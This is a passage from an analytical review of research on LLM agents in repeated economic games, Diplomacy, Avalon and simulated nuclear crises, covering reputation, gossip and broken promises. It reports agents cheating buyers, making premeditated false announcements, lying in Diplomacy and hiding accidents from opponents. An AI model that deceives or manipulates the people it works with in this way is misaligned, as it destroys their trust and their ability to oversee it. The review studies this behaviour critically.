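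When agents played this version only once, selfish sellers asked on average for $5 for the cheap treatment and $9 for the thorough one. Both prices were $3 above cost, so these sellers had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong treatment, yet no buyer entered. Default sellers asked for $4 and $7, which earned them $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the thorough one and so gave them a reason to under-treat. A buyer who noticed this would have expected to earn $1 and stayed out, but every buyer entered. Buyers were right to distrust the selfish sellers, who intended to cheat even with equal markups, but their choices did not follow the sellers' incentives.

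Buyers' attention to price also concentrated the market. A GPT-5.1 seller who had any customers in a round had about three of the four customers on average, compared with about 1.5 for a human seller. Customers of selfish and default sellers paid between $3.90 and $4.70 on average, while human buyers paid between $5.30 and $5.80. A seller with three customers could have lost a lot of money from a bad record, but buyers didn't punish cheating enough to make honesty more profitable.

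Changing one sentence of the sellers' prompt had a much larger effect than identifying them. Sellers whose prompt said they cared only about fairness between themselves and the buyer under-treated in 2 per cent of cases when anonymous and 5 per cent when identifiable. But all four sellers in a market had the same prompt, so a buyer who left one selfish seller could only go to another. In the lending game, a record is useful because some borrowers are honest and others are not. A market with both selfish and fair-minded sellers would better test whether buyers can tell them apart from experience.

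### Whom did the partner defect against?

A buyer with only private experience has to be cheated to learn that a seller cheats. A public record avoids this, but agents still have to interpret it. Suppose Ann defected in the last round. This looks bad, unless her partner was Bob, who had exploited someone the round before. Ann may then have been punishing Bob, which the group needs some members to do.

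A first-order record contains only Ann's own games, while a higher-order record also covers what her partners had done before they met her. If Ann defects against Bob to punish him for cheating earlier, a first-order record makes her look like a cheat, and her next partner may punish her in turn. An agent who cooperates with everyone, including Bob, keeps a clean record and leaves the punishing to others, which game theorists call second-order free riding.

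Under one simple rule, every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner who is in good standing. If Bob has lost his good standing, Ann can punish him by defecting and still keep hers. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this rule can sustain full cooperation when agents see the whole higher-order record and the game is likely enough to continue. Each agent would also be willing to carry out the punishments it requires. With a first-order record, they prove that an equilibrium with full cooperation still exists, but it may depend on threats that an agent would rather not carry out.

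In these experiments, a program wrote the record, so nobody could falsify it, and agents saw only the last three rounds. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Game | Played once | Higher-order record | First-order record | Same partner | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
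| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Results varied widely around the average from game to game. Public records helped a good deal in the trust game but not at all in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a number and the one with the lower number earns more. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, most of the models defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time in the first round. The records therefore showed a lot of defection from the start, so later partners had little good behaviour to reward.

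Mediators and contracts worked better because they change what a player can gain in the current round. Neither requires a stranger to read a history correctly and respond to it. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who chooses to delegate to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who delegate to this mediator get 2 points each, and a player who refuses while the other delegates gets at most 1. A contract transfers points between the players. If each agrees to give the other 2 points for cooperating, a player earns one point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

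### Why good behaviour went unrewarded

Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. This comparison mixes the effect of the partner's record with the effect of the agent's own experience, so it doesn't show that a good record was worse than none. Because all the agents started together, only first-round partners had no history. By the time a partner had a record of cooperation, the agent had usually met several others and may have lost points to some of them. An experimenter could separate the two effects by introducing newcomers in later rounds.

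Even so, the reasoning traces suggest that a good record had little influence on the models' moves. Reciprocity occasionally appeared as a reason for a move when models kept the same partner, but not when they saw a stranger's record. With strangers, 58 per cent of the traces mentioned uncertainty about what the other player intended or would do.

Another result makes it doubtful that the models cooperated to protect their own reputations. In the prisoner's dilemma with a first-order record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent. An agent that valued its reputation would cooperate more as that chance rose, because a longer future gives it more to protect, and payoffs should then increase. With a higher-order record, the payoffs were 1.47, 1.36 and 1.41, so they did not show the expected increase either.

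Tewolde and colleagues suggest that higher-order information, or the way they presented it, may hurt models more than it helps them. The nested histories are hard to follow, because each line about a partner has further lines beneath it about that partner's partners. But higher-order records did not always do worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did slightly better than first-order records when both covered only two rounds, and also when the chance of another round was 90 per cent. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so these small differences could be noise. The gap between any public record and a fixed partner is much larger and more reliable.

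### Gossip that passes judgement

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents write the record themselves. The study tested the ALIGN system in a donation game with nine agents. In each round, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. Each pair meets only once, so the recipient can never donate to that donor in return. Each agent has eight meetings, four as donor and four as recipient.

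A round of ALIGN works as follows:

1. The donor reads all earlier gossip and its own history, and decides whether to give.
2. The recipient sees the decision and chooses a tone for its message: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism.
3. The recipient writes a short message about the donor, which goes into a permanent log that every agent can read.
4. Both agents write a note to themselves about how to earn more, which they see again in later rounds.

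This is closer to online reviews than to private gossip, since everyone reads every message. But only the recipient knows what the donor did, and nothing forces the recipient to report it accurately.

Suppose that donors give only to agents whom nobody has reported for refusing. A donor who gives loses 1 point now and can expect 5 in its next turn as recipient. If it discounts payoffs by a factor γ per round, giving is worthwhile as long as γ is at least 1/5. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so reputation was easily worth protecting. Their proof also requires recipients to tell the truth, but a recipient's message affects only how others treat the donor, so the recipient gains nothing from either lying or being honest.

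If the game has a known last round, backward induction rules out giving, with or without gossip. Without gossip, a donor gains nothing by giving in a game with no known end either, because no future partner will hear about it. The table shows how often donors gave, in per cent. Zhu and colleagues stopped every game after 36 rounds, but told agents in the open-ended games that play would continue indefinitely.

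| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, but five of the eight gave almost only when gossip and the lack of a known end together made giving worthwhile. This is good evidence that models can cooperate for the sake of their reputation. The exception is GPT-4o Mini, which gave almost as often when the end was known, so its giving doesn't show that it took the future into account.

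Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives and that chat models often cooperate against their own interest. The cleanest evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, which they tested with its reasoning on and off. Reasoning made little difference in the donation game. It mattered more in a version where both partners chose at once, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In that version, with gossip and no known end to the game, DeepSeek cooperated 100 per cent of the time with reasoning and 68 per cent without. Reasoning therefore seems to help, but the model could follow the incentives in the simpler donation game without it.

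The prompt suggested to the agents that reputation might matter, though it did not tell them to cooperate. It described them as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, told donors that all future agents would be able to read the recipient's message, and pointed out that messages might influence how others acted.

Models that gave almost nothing in the game with a known end cannot have been building a good reputation to exploit later. They refused from the start, in line with backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, often cooperated until the last round in Affonso's ten-round dilemmas. The older models in this study did not try that strategy under gossip, with a new partner in every meeting and a prompt that emphasised rational self-interest. Llama 4 Maverick, which gave about half the time, might have tried it, but we can't tell from its average whether it gave mainly in the early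 rounds.

### Lies, errors and empty signals

Gossip can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite publicly praised an agent for cooperating when the agent had just refused to give. In another, Qwen3-235B condemned an agent for defecting when it had cooperated. The table includes games with false messages, so its figures for the open-ended games show how much cooperation survived such mistakes.

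Zhu and colleagues then attacked the system, first by adding an agent that never gave and never wrote a message. As reports about it accumulated, the others gave to it less and less. Next, they added two liars who never gave, praised each other and accused everyone else of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the liars.

Agents could catch these liars by comparing the log with what they knew. An agent that had just given to a liar, then read a message saying it had refused, would have reason to distrust the message's author. An agent that had met one liar as a recipient would know that the other liar's praise of that partner was false. The attack was fairly crude, though, because the liars' own behaviour exposed them. A more careful liar could give in most rounds and falsely accuse only a few rivals, or wait until others trusted it before starting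 to cheat. An honest log would show nothing wrong with such an agent until it had already done harm.

In a further test, donors could also report on themselves. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported truthfully. Weaker models sometimes refused to give and then claimed they had given, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run. These lies were easy to detect because the recipient could contradict them. Detection would be harder in Erlei and Meub's market, where a buyer often can't tell what the seller did.

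A record can also fail because agents don't agree on what it means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 and didn't tell the agents which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive, several models did worse than with full messages. In a written message, an agent can both describe what happened and condemn it, which makes it easier for other agents to know how to respond.

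### Does cooperation need altruists at the start?

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents choose whom they deal with. Their system, RepuNet, represents the group as a network in which a link from one agent to another means the first is willing to interact with the second.

After two agents meet, each writes a description of the other's reputation, with a score from −1 to 1. Each also updates its view of its own reputation. Depending on how satisfied it was, an agent may then gossip about its partner to a third agent, which revises its opinion of the partner. Finally, agents decide whether to keep or cut their links. The language model makes all these judgements, and no formula calculates the scores.

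Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a prisoner's dilemma, a task where agents could volunteer to share a resource, and an investment game. Cooperation collapsed in all three without RepuNet but lasted with it. With RepuNet, agents with good reputations also formed tight clusters, and exploitative agents became isolated. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation and sometimes made it collapse completely.

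Zhu and colleagues object that Ren and colleagues planted altruistic agents in the population. If so, the result may show only that a reputation system helps generous agents find each other, not that selfish agents become cooperative because they care about their reputation. Ren and colleagues do give each agent a personal description, which influences how the agent sees its own reputation, whether it gossips and which links it keeps. A generous character could therefore affect the outcome in several ways.

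The collapse without RepuNet partly answers this objection. If the same characters stopped cooperating without the reputation system, their generosity was not enough to sustain cooperation, though it may still have been necessary. In the lending game, even selfish borrowers repay for a while if lenders think some borrowers are honest, and a few real altruists could support a similar belief.

ALIGN is better evidence that cooperation doesn't require planted altruists. All its agents had the same self-interested goal, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning went from never giving to always giving when agents could gossip. But some models may have learned generosity in training. GPT-4o Mini, with the same instructions, gave 36 per cent of the time without gossip, so a group of its copies may not need a designer to add altruists. Researchers could test whether RepuNet needs them by giving every agent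 a selfish description and seeing whether cooperation still lasts.

Ren and colleagues also found that their agents preferred to share good news about others, whereas people tend to prefer bad news. This can distort a record without anyone lying. Suppose agents pass on nine in ten good experiences but only one in ten bad ones. A partner who cooperates half the time will then seem to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, judging from gossip alone. A listener who knew about this habit could treat silence as a warning, but would also need to know how many meetings had produced no gossip.

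### Where a record changed behaviour

Reputation had the least effect in the market where buyers knew least about sellers' past behavior. In Zhu and colleagues' market, the buyer learned whether the seller had supplied high or low quality and could tell everyone. Gossip generally raised the agents' returns. In Erlei and Meub's market, buyers could detect only under-treatment, and nobody else heard about it. Buyers also tended to return to sellers with low prices who had already failed them, so sellers risked little even when buyers detected under-treatment.

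The agents in Erlei and Meub's game knew when it would end, which may also have affected their behaviour. But human players under almost the same rules cheated less when buyers could recognise them, so a fixed number of rounds doesn't by itself make a record useless.

It is harder to explain why public histories had so little effect in Tewolde and colleagues' games when gossip had so much in ALIGN. In both studies, the partner's act was visible, the game had no known end, and agents read in the prompt that their behaviour might affect how others treated them later. Reputation was also worth protecting in both, but more so in ALIGN, where a gift gave the recipient five times what the giver gave up. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gave the partner only twice what the cooperator gave up.

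The records also differed. ALIGN's agents read the complete log, in which earlier partners had often said whether a donor deserved praise or blame. Tewolde and colleagues' agents saw three rounds of moves and scores, and had to decide for themselves whether a defection was a betrayal or a justified punishment. The poor results with 0s and 1s suggest that the earlier partners' judgments matter.

Each ALIGN group consisted of copies of one model, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models. Copies are likely to interpret a message the same way and agree on what deserves punishment. In a mixed group, a single model that defects in the first round can lead others to defect, which makes their records look bad to every agent they meet afterwards. Testing ALIGN's gossip log in mixed groups would show whether written verdicts can overcome this, or whether ALIGN's agents cooperated mainly because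 they were dealing with copies of themselves.

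## Broken promises and remembered opponents

The agents in Zhu and colleagues' gossip games judged one another by whether they gave. If agents also announce their moves in advance, their partners can compare words with actions, and an agent can earn a reputation for honesty as well as for cooperation. The two don't always go together. If friends are splitting a restaurant bill, a diner who says she will order lobster and then does has kept her word, but the others still pay for part of it.

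### A plan, an announcement and a move

*When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games, including one about sharing a restaurant bill. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and each group played 20 times. A round went as follows:

1. Each agent privately writes down the move it intends to make and what it will tell the others.
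2. The agents announce their moves one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its real move.
4. Each agent learns what everyone did and earned, writes a short assessment of every other agent and gives it a trust score from 1 to 5.

The assessments and scores then appear in the prompt for the next round's private plan. An agent does not have to do what it announced. A broken announcement is premeditated if the announcement already differed from the private plan, and impulsive if the agent announced what it had planned and then changed its move.

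premeditation rate = broken announcements that differed from the plan ÷ all broken announcements

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses 5 points unless at least one agent volunteers, and those who don't volunteer earn 1 point more than those who do. GPT-5.2 broke 29.2 per cent of its announcements in this game. Premeditated breaks made up 1.3 percentage points of this, a premeditation rate of 4.5 per cent. The other 27.9 percentage points were impulsive breaks, in which GPT-5.2 announced the move it planned and then changed it after hearing the others.

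The table shows the percentage of announcements that each model broke when all five agents ran on it, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners' dilemma | Others pay most of the cost of an expensive dish | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
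| Fishing | The lake collapses if the total catch is too big | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Everyone would rather someone else volunteered | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public goods | A token given to the pool returns 0.3 to the giver | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 (76) | 0 (none) | 25 (75) |

In the first round, Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game and broke every one in the diners' dilemma and the public goods game. Over all ten rounds, however, no model covered the full range from perfect honesty to near-total deviation that the paper's summary attributes to a single model. The 0 per cent deviation rate was Claude's and the 99 per cent rate was Llama's.

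The payoffs explain much of this contrast. In the weakest-link game, an agent earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If the other four put in 5 units, an agent earns 5 points by doing the same and 4 by putting in 4 units, so it has no reason to break a promise of full effort. All the Claude agents promised 5 and delivered it in every round. In the diners' dilemma, ordering the expensive dish earns an agent 3.80 more, whatever the others order.

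### Keeping one's word without cooperating

Each diner earns 3.00 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2.00 if everyone orders the expensive one. In the first round, every Claude agent said it would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Claude agents went against only 6 per cent of their announcements in the second round, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds.

The agents mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish, but they did not become more cooperative. Their average payoff stayed at almost exactly 2.00 throughout, so they must have kept ordering the expensive one.

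In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements at first, but fewer than one in ten by the last round. As their announcements became more honest, Claude's groups cooperated more, while GPT-5.2's groups stopped cooperating. Their payoffs imply that by the last round the Claude agents were giving about 2.1 of their 5 tokens to the common pool and the GPT-5.2 agents almost nothing.

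Llama did the reverse of Claude in the diners' dilemma. It broke 98 per cent of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Llama agents earned 2.99 per round on average, while GPT-5.2 agents, who broke their word about as often, earned 2.00. The paper doesn't explain why Llama made these announcements, but once partners have noticed the pattern, they can predict its order as well as if it kept its word 98 per cent of the time.

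Llama's broken promises sometimes did harm. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98 per cent of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and every agent lost 5 points.

Broken promises therefore have to be counted separately according to who gains from them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine models in single rounds of the same six games. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only by harming it. They also broke promises to help the group, giving up some of their own payoff, in 28 per cent of the cases where they could. For example, they caught fewer fish than announced so that the lake would not collapse. Llama's orders in the diners' dilemma were similar, since each cheap dish lowered the agent's own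 payoff by 3.80 and saved each of the other four diners 1.20.

### Do the trust scores work as reputations?

The trust scores in *When Agents Lie* tracked one aspect of agents' conduct, whether they kept their word. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, average trust scores tended to be lower where the rate of broken announcements was higher, with a correlation of about −0.87.

The scores did not reliably show who cooperated. Llama agents ordered the cheap dish in nearly every round, yet gave one another an average score of 1.07, close to the minimum. Claude agents ordered the expensive dish throughout, and their scores rose from 1.00 to 2.92. Part of the problem is that the scale combined defection with lying, with 1 meaning "will definitely defect/lie". An agent that openly announces a defection is defecting but not lying. GPT-5.2 agents seem to have given more weight to honesty,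 because they scored one another at about 2 in the public goods game even once they were honestly announcing that they would give nothing.

A reputation should also change how others treat its owner, and it is doubtful that these scores did. A diner who distrusts one person at the table can't act against that person alone, as a lender can by refusing a loan. The diner can only order the expensive dish, which raises the bill for all the others equally. The trust scores also appeared only in the prompt for the private plan, not in the prompt for the final move. No group played without the scores, so it is impossible to tell how much they mattered.

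The agents also had little reason to build a good reputation. The first-round prompt did not mention later rounds, and no prompt specified when the game would end. The study therefore can't show whether a model would keep its promises for nine rounds to profit from breaking one in the tenth.

### One Llama at a table of four others

The table shows average payoffs in the diners' dilemma when one agent ran on a different model from the other four and announced first.

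| Single agent | Other four | Single agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and were still there after ten. *When Agents Lie* attributes them to how the models interpret the announcements. On this account, Llama orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, as if they had committed to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

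The all-Llama groups make this explanation doubtful. Every agent in them announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, so Llama was not simply following announcements. It may just tend to order the cheap dish. A single Llama agent grouped with GPT-5.2 or Claude did order it less often, but still often enough to lose. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude, compared with nearly 100 per cent in the all-Llama groups.

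Llama's trust scores did not protect it against Claude. Its average trust in the four Claude agents rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five, although they were earning 2.60 more per round than it was. Claude broke only 14 per cent of its announcements in these groups, so the rising score may have been a fair judgement of its honesty. Llama's average trust in the GPT-5.2 agents, which reduced its earnings less, rose only from 1.21 to 1.77 over the same period.

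One result contradicts the general pattern. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 1.53. Two Llama agents still lost heavily when they joined three Claude agents. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the result suggests that Llama doesn't always do badly against GPT-5.2.

A gap in payoffs also isn't always a sign of exploitation. The paper describes the gaps in the El Farol game as small, but its detailed results for that game include the largest gap of all. A single Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 per round, while the four Llama agents with it earned 0.04. The Llama agents had earned almost nothing in their own groups too, because they nearly always stayed at home, so Claude was taking a place at the bar that nobody else was using.

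### What a written plan proves

The two studies of broken promises seem to disagree about intent. In the diners' dilemma, nearly all the broken announcements in *When Agents Lie* were premeditated. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for signs of awareness, and for most models it gave most of the breaks low ratings. They conclude that models mostly pursue the higher payoff without reflecting on the promise.

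The prompts may account for much of the difference. *When Agents Lie* asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say in public, which invites the agent to consider giving two different answers. Shi and colleagues chose the announcement themselves, told the model it had made that announcement, and asked for a move with brief reasoning. A model that left the promise out of its reasoning may have overlooked it, or may have seen no reason to mention a promise it had never chosen to make.

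A private plan shows that the agent had described the deception before making its announcement. It is weaker evidence that an intention to deceive caused the move, because the program copied the plan into the prompt for the final choice. An agent that had written "I'll announce cheap but order expensive" read this again just before ordering, and may have followed it like any other instruction. Researchers could test this by replacing the plan with a different one and checking whether the move changes. *When Agents Lie* calls its measure "self-reported" premeditation.

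Written plans can still help someone supervising the agents. A program that compared plans with announcements would have caught nearly every broken promise in the diners' dilemma before the agents moved, but it would have missed more than 95 per cent of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the volunteer's dilemma.

### CICERO and its reputation among people

Meta's CICERO, an earlier system, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing enforces their agreements. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how a planning program chose CICERO's moves and a separate language model wrote messages to match them. In 40 anonymous online games, CICERO scored more than twice the average of the human players.

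Bakhtin and colleagues based CICERO's messages about the current turn on the moves it planned to make at the time, partly to keep it honest. This discouraged premeditated lies about the current turn, but CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message and played the final version, so it could still abandon a promise a moment after making it. The plans for later turns came from a model that imitated human players.

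Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the transcripts for *AI Deception* and found many broken agreements. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It next promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because CICERO planned the attack before making its promise to England.

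The order of the messages supports them. However, CICERO kept recalculating its plans, so it may have had one plan when it wrote to Germany and another when it wrote to England. The plans stored at each message would show whether this happened. Another lie fell outside the honesty mechanism, which covered only moves. After a technical fault stopped CICERO for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

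In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared how often CICERO and people broke their promises, which selected transcripts can't show. They used 24 games between CICERO and people who knew that some of their opponents were machines. A program flagged messages that committed the sender to a move the sender then didn't make. These made up 0.76 per cent of CICERO's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. The comparison is rough, because only about half of the flagged messages were real broken promises and the program missed almost three in ten of the real ones.

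People nevertheless trusted CICERO less. They suspected 14.4 per cent of its messages of being lies, and 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They also lied to it more. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that players marked about 5 per cent of their messages to CICERO as deliberate lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people.

CICERO's reputation was therefore worse than its record. One reason may be that people are bad at spotting lies. Recipients caught five of the 45 lies that people told one another, and random guessing at the same rate would have caught about three. CICERO also won 20 of the 24 games, and players may have mistaken strong attacks for betrayals. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, its own honesty did little to protect it from being lied to.

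General-purpose language models have since played Diplomacy too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that, over eight games per model, the share of promises they broke ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. These figures can't be compared with CICERO's, because they are shares of promises rather than of messages, and most messages contain no promise. They also count indirect violations and failures to act as broken promises.

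### Fifty games with the same opponents

CICERO's opponents usually met it for one game at a time. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five agents play 50 games of Avalon together and remember one another between games. All five were copies of GPT-5.1, named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve.

In each game, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and a good player called Merlin know who is evil. The players vote on small teams to send on missions. Good team members must make the mission succeed, but an evil one may secretly sabotage it. The good side wins after three successful missions, unless the evil side then identifies Merlin. After each game, every agent learned all the roles and wrote a brief observation about each of the other agents. It saw these observations again in later games.

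The agents did use these memories in their discussions, where Ellawela counted 105 references to earlier games, about two per game. Over the 50 games, they most often described Alice as "straightforward" and Charlie as "subtle". Ellawela takes this as evidence of stable reputations, but the totals don't show whether the descriptions settled over time, which would require comparing early games with late ones. Some differences between players were also small. The agents called Charlie "subtle" 38 times and Diana 35 times.

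The descriptions depended much more clearly on a player's role. The table shows how many times agents used each word to describe three of the players.

| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

A player would be good in about 30 of the 50 games and evil in about 20, so chance can't explain why "straightforward" was so rare for evil players. But the agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles. They may have called Bob subtle because they had just read that he was evil, so the counts don't show that anyone could recognise his evil play during a game.

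### Did anyone use a good name to deceive?

Ellawela ranked the players by how many favourable words others had used about them in the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the top two, Alice and Diana, joined 46 per cent more approved teams than the bottom two, Bob and Eve. The gap was still 38 per cent when Ellawela left out the times players had chosen themselves.

A good reputation therefore helped a player, although it was little guide to whether that player could be trusted. The program drew new roles at random for every game, and the agents were copies of one model, so Alice was as likely to be evil as Bob. A record of repayment can reveal a borrower's type in the lending game because the type stays the same, but a record from earlier games of Avalon could at most help others recognise how someone plays when evil. Some of the agents saw the danger of relying on these records, and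 in game 35 Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

However, the ranking comes from a single series of games, and Ellawela doesn't adjust for the roles that players happened to draw in the second half of the series. It is also unclear whether Alice and Diana got onto more teams when they were evil, or did more damage on the teams they joined. Without that information, the study can't show that anyone exploited a reputation from one game in the next.

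The evidence of deception within a game is better. An evil player can let early missions succeed to gain trust, then sabotage a later one. Ellawela varied how long the model reasoned before acting. Evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 with low effort. The agents in those 12 games also remembered earlier games, so successful deception in one may have encouraged them to try it again.

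An evil player who lets the first mission succeed may be trying to avoid getting caught rather than following a long-term plan. That mission's team has only two members, so if one is good and the mission fails, the good player knows the other sabotaged it. The deception also wasn't spontaneous, since the prompt told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy.

Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten players. Evil players won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Memory should have helped them win more often if they had profited from the good reputations they had built in earlier games.

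## Simulated nuclear crises: was a reputation for restraint built to be exploited?

In Ellawela's games, the prompt told the evil players to deceive the others. A stronger claim is that models build trust unprompted and then take advantage of it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. Payne writes in an essay about the results, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them".

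A model that notices its opponent expects restraint can exploit that reputation by striking. It cultivated the reputation only if it held back earlier in order to create that expectation. The study contains some evidence that models exploited their opponents' expectations, but very little that they had held back to create them.

### How each turn worked

Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. One side led State Alpha, which had more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne also gave each one a level, from −95 to 1000. These are the levels that matter most here:

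| Level | Option |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 350 | Target the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Carry out a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones |
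| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

Each turn had three phases, and the program passed on what a model wrote in one phase to the next:

1. **Reflection:** The model assesses the crisis and rates its opponent's credibility, including whether the opponent does what it announces and carries out its threats.
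2. **Forecast:** The model predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
3. **Decision:** The model announces an intended action, called its signal. It then chooses its real action, which may be different, and explains how this fits its forecast.

Both sides then acted simultaneously. Territory shifted towards the side with the higher action, and more territory shifted when the gap between the two actions was larger. A 5-point lead won the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

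Neither side saw the other's signal until the next turn. One passage in the paper describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but the procedure in the appendix rules this out. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead an opponent about the current turn, though it could affect how much the opponent believed later threats. To surprise an opponent, a model had to act differently from what its past behaviour suggested.

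Each prompt showed the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. Nuclear escalations that went far beyond a signal stayed in the prompt for longer, with a weight that fell by about 15 per cent per turn. Payne also added random accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Each action at level 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced. An accident was visible only to the model that had it, and no model disclosed any of the 46 accidents to its opponent.

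### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

In the nine open-ended games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The scenarios in the other twelve games set a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Signals matched |
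|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 | 50% |

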